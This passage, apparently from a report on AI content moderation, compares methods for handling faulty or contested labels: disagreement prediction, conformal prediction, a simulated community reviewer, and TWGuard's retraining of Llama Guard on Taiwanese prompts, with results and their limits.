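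| Votes and reasons combined (the new method) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement about 200 posts | 0.73 | 0.56 |

When all five runs used the same instruction, the new method's F1 fell to 0.50, so its advantage came from varying the instructions, not from repeating the runs.

Predicting disagreement doesn't reliably find mistakes. One post complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built, and the labels from both the runs and the labellers were split, but a moderator who could see who "these people" were might find it easy to judge. If models and labellers all misread a phrase in a dialect, there is no disagreement to detect, and the post never reaches someone who understands it. The study also didn't test whether the method helped moderators make better decisions.

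Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, measured doubt with conformal prediction, which uses a set of labelled examples to judge how unusual a new answer is. In a common version, a company checks what probability the model gave to the human answer for each example. If it was at least 0.2 for 90% of the examples, the company keeps every answer to a new post that has a probability of at least 0.2. If the new posts resemble the examples, the kept answers will include the human one about 90% of the time. When the company keeps both "violates" and "acceptable", it sends the post to a moderator.

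Lai and colleagues tested four fairly small models on four moderation datasets. The models were less certain about posts on which labellers disagreed, which is encouraging for this approach. But when a model gave an answer that no labeller had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A platform that sent only uncertain answers to moderators would miss many of these cases. They suggest using their method to direct posts to suitable reviewers, but they measured how models' uncertainty relates to people's labels, not how well such a system would work, so they have no score to compare with Wawer and Chudziak's.

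Another approach replaces the human reviewer with a simulated one. In Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak's *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), when a language model's classification of a post was uncertain, the system also queried a second model, which was given information from Wikipedia about the group concerned. On 600 short texts about six groups, the system caught 75% of the hateful ones on average, while ordinary prompts caught between 42% and 59%. Its balanced accuracy of 0.86 implies that it also cleared about 97% of the harmless texts. But giving a model information about a community doesn't make it a member, and one simulated member can't represent the disagreement that Chance and colleagues found within such groups.

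### Retraining a model for Taiwan

A model that doesn't know the local slang may be confidently wrong, and more training on local examples may then help. TWGuard, the filter for chatbot prompts in Taiwan, shows how this can work.

Chu and colleagues started with records of chatbot conversations and posts from PTT, a Taiwanese forum. At least two people labelled each prompt picked out by an initial screening, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 669 violations. To get more, the researchers had a language model without the usual safety restrictions turn harmless prompts into harmful ones, and kept 633 that people confirmed as violations. They then trained Llama Guard on most of the data and tested it on 665 other items from the same collection.

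| | Llama Guard | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations, out of 133 | 58 | 8 |
| Wrongful flags, out of 532 acceptable prompts | 14 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |

About 69% of the violations that Llama Guard missed were phrased as gossipy questions, a style common on Taiwanese forums. One example was the question of how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry, which, read literally, is only a request for a number.

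Qwen3Guard, a Chinese model trained on far more Mandarin text, wrongly flagged 21 prompts on its strict setting, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Some Mandarin-speaking places treat such a request as sensitive, but the labellers in Taiwan considered it ordinary political discussion. Training on text in the local language can therefore change the standard a model applies as well as its knowledge of slang, and the argument over who should set local standards applies here too.

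The test also included gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the highest rate of wrongful flags at 7.0%. Chu and colleagues gave it Llama Guard's general policy, so a policy written for Taiwan might have improved the result.

TWGuard's own results are probably too favourable. The test items came from the same sources and labellers as the training data, so the test couldn't reveal the labellers' shared mistakes. The acceptable items had also scored low in the first screening by older moderation tools, so the test left out harmless prompts that those tools had scored high, which are the ones a filter is most likely to flag wrongly. On an outside collection of real chatbot prompts, TWGuard reached an F1 of 0.645, better than Llama Guard's 0.538 but far below the 0.965 it reached on its own test.

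A version of the method trained on only 1,078 examples had an F1 of 0.956 on the Taiwanese test, so a smaller company or a community group might be able to afford something similar.

### Which label faults each method can repair

The three kinds of faulty label need different remedies. In the newspaper example, Ben clicked the wrong button, Carla answered a question that didn't match the rule, and Ana and Dev reasonably disagreed.

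| Method | Slip | Mismatched label | Contested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Reduces its weight | Keeps it | Records the split |
| Jury learning | Reduces its weight | Keeps it | Lets the operator choose whose view counts |
| Policy-reading moderator | Avoids it, except in labels used for training or tests | Can repair it if the model follows the full rule | Applies the rule-writer's view |
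| Sending posts to people | Can correct the decision if the post reaches a moderator | Can correct the decision if the moderator applies the full rule | Leaves the choice to the moderator |
| Local training | Repairs it only if someone checks the labels | Keeps it unless the new question matches the rule | Applies the local labellers' view |

Large platforms already send doubtful posts to people, and Neumann and colleagues note that human moderators now mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. OpenAI runs an AI moderator that reads the policy in its own products, and Meta's reinforcement learning study used data from its platforms. The trials of soft labels, jury learning and ways to pick out doubtful posts used only research datasets. TWGuard used data from real users but was tested offline. None of these trials measured whether a working platform made fewer wrong decisions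 after adopting the method.

A platform can combine some of the methods. For example, a model that reads the policy can send doubtful posts to local moderators. But soft labels and juries require labellers to give their own opinions, while a model that enforces a policy requires them to apply guidelines. The newspaper would therefore have to choose between these two kinds of labelling before sending any comments to the contractor.
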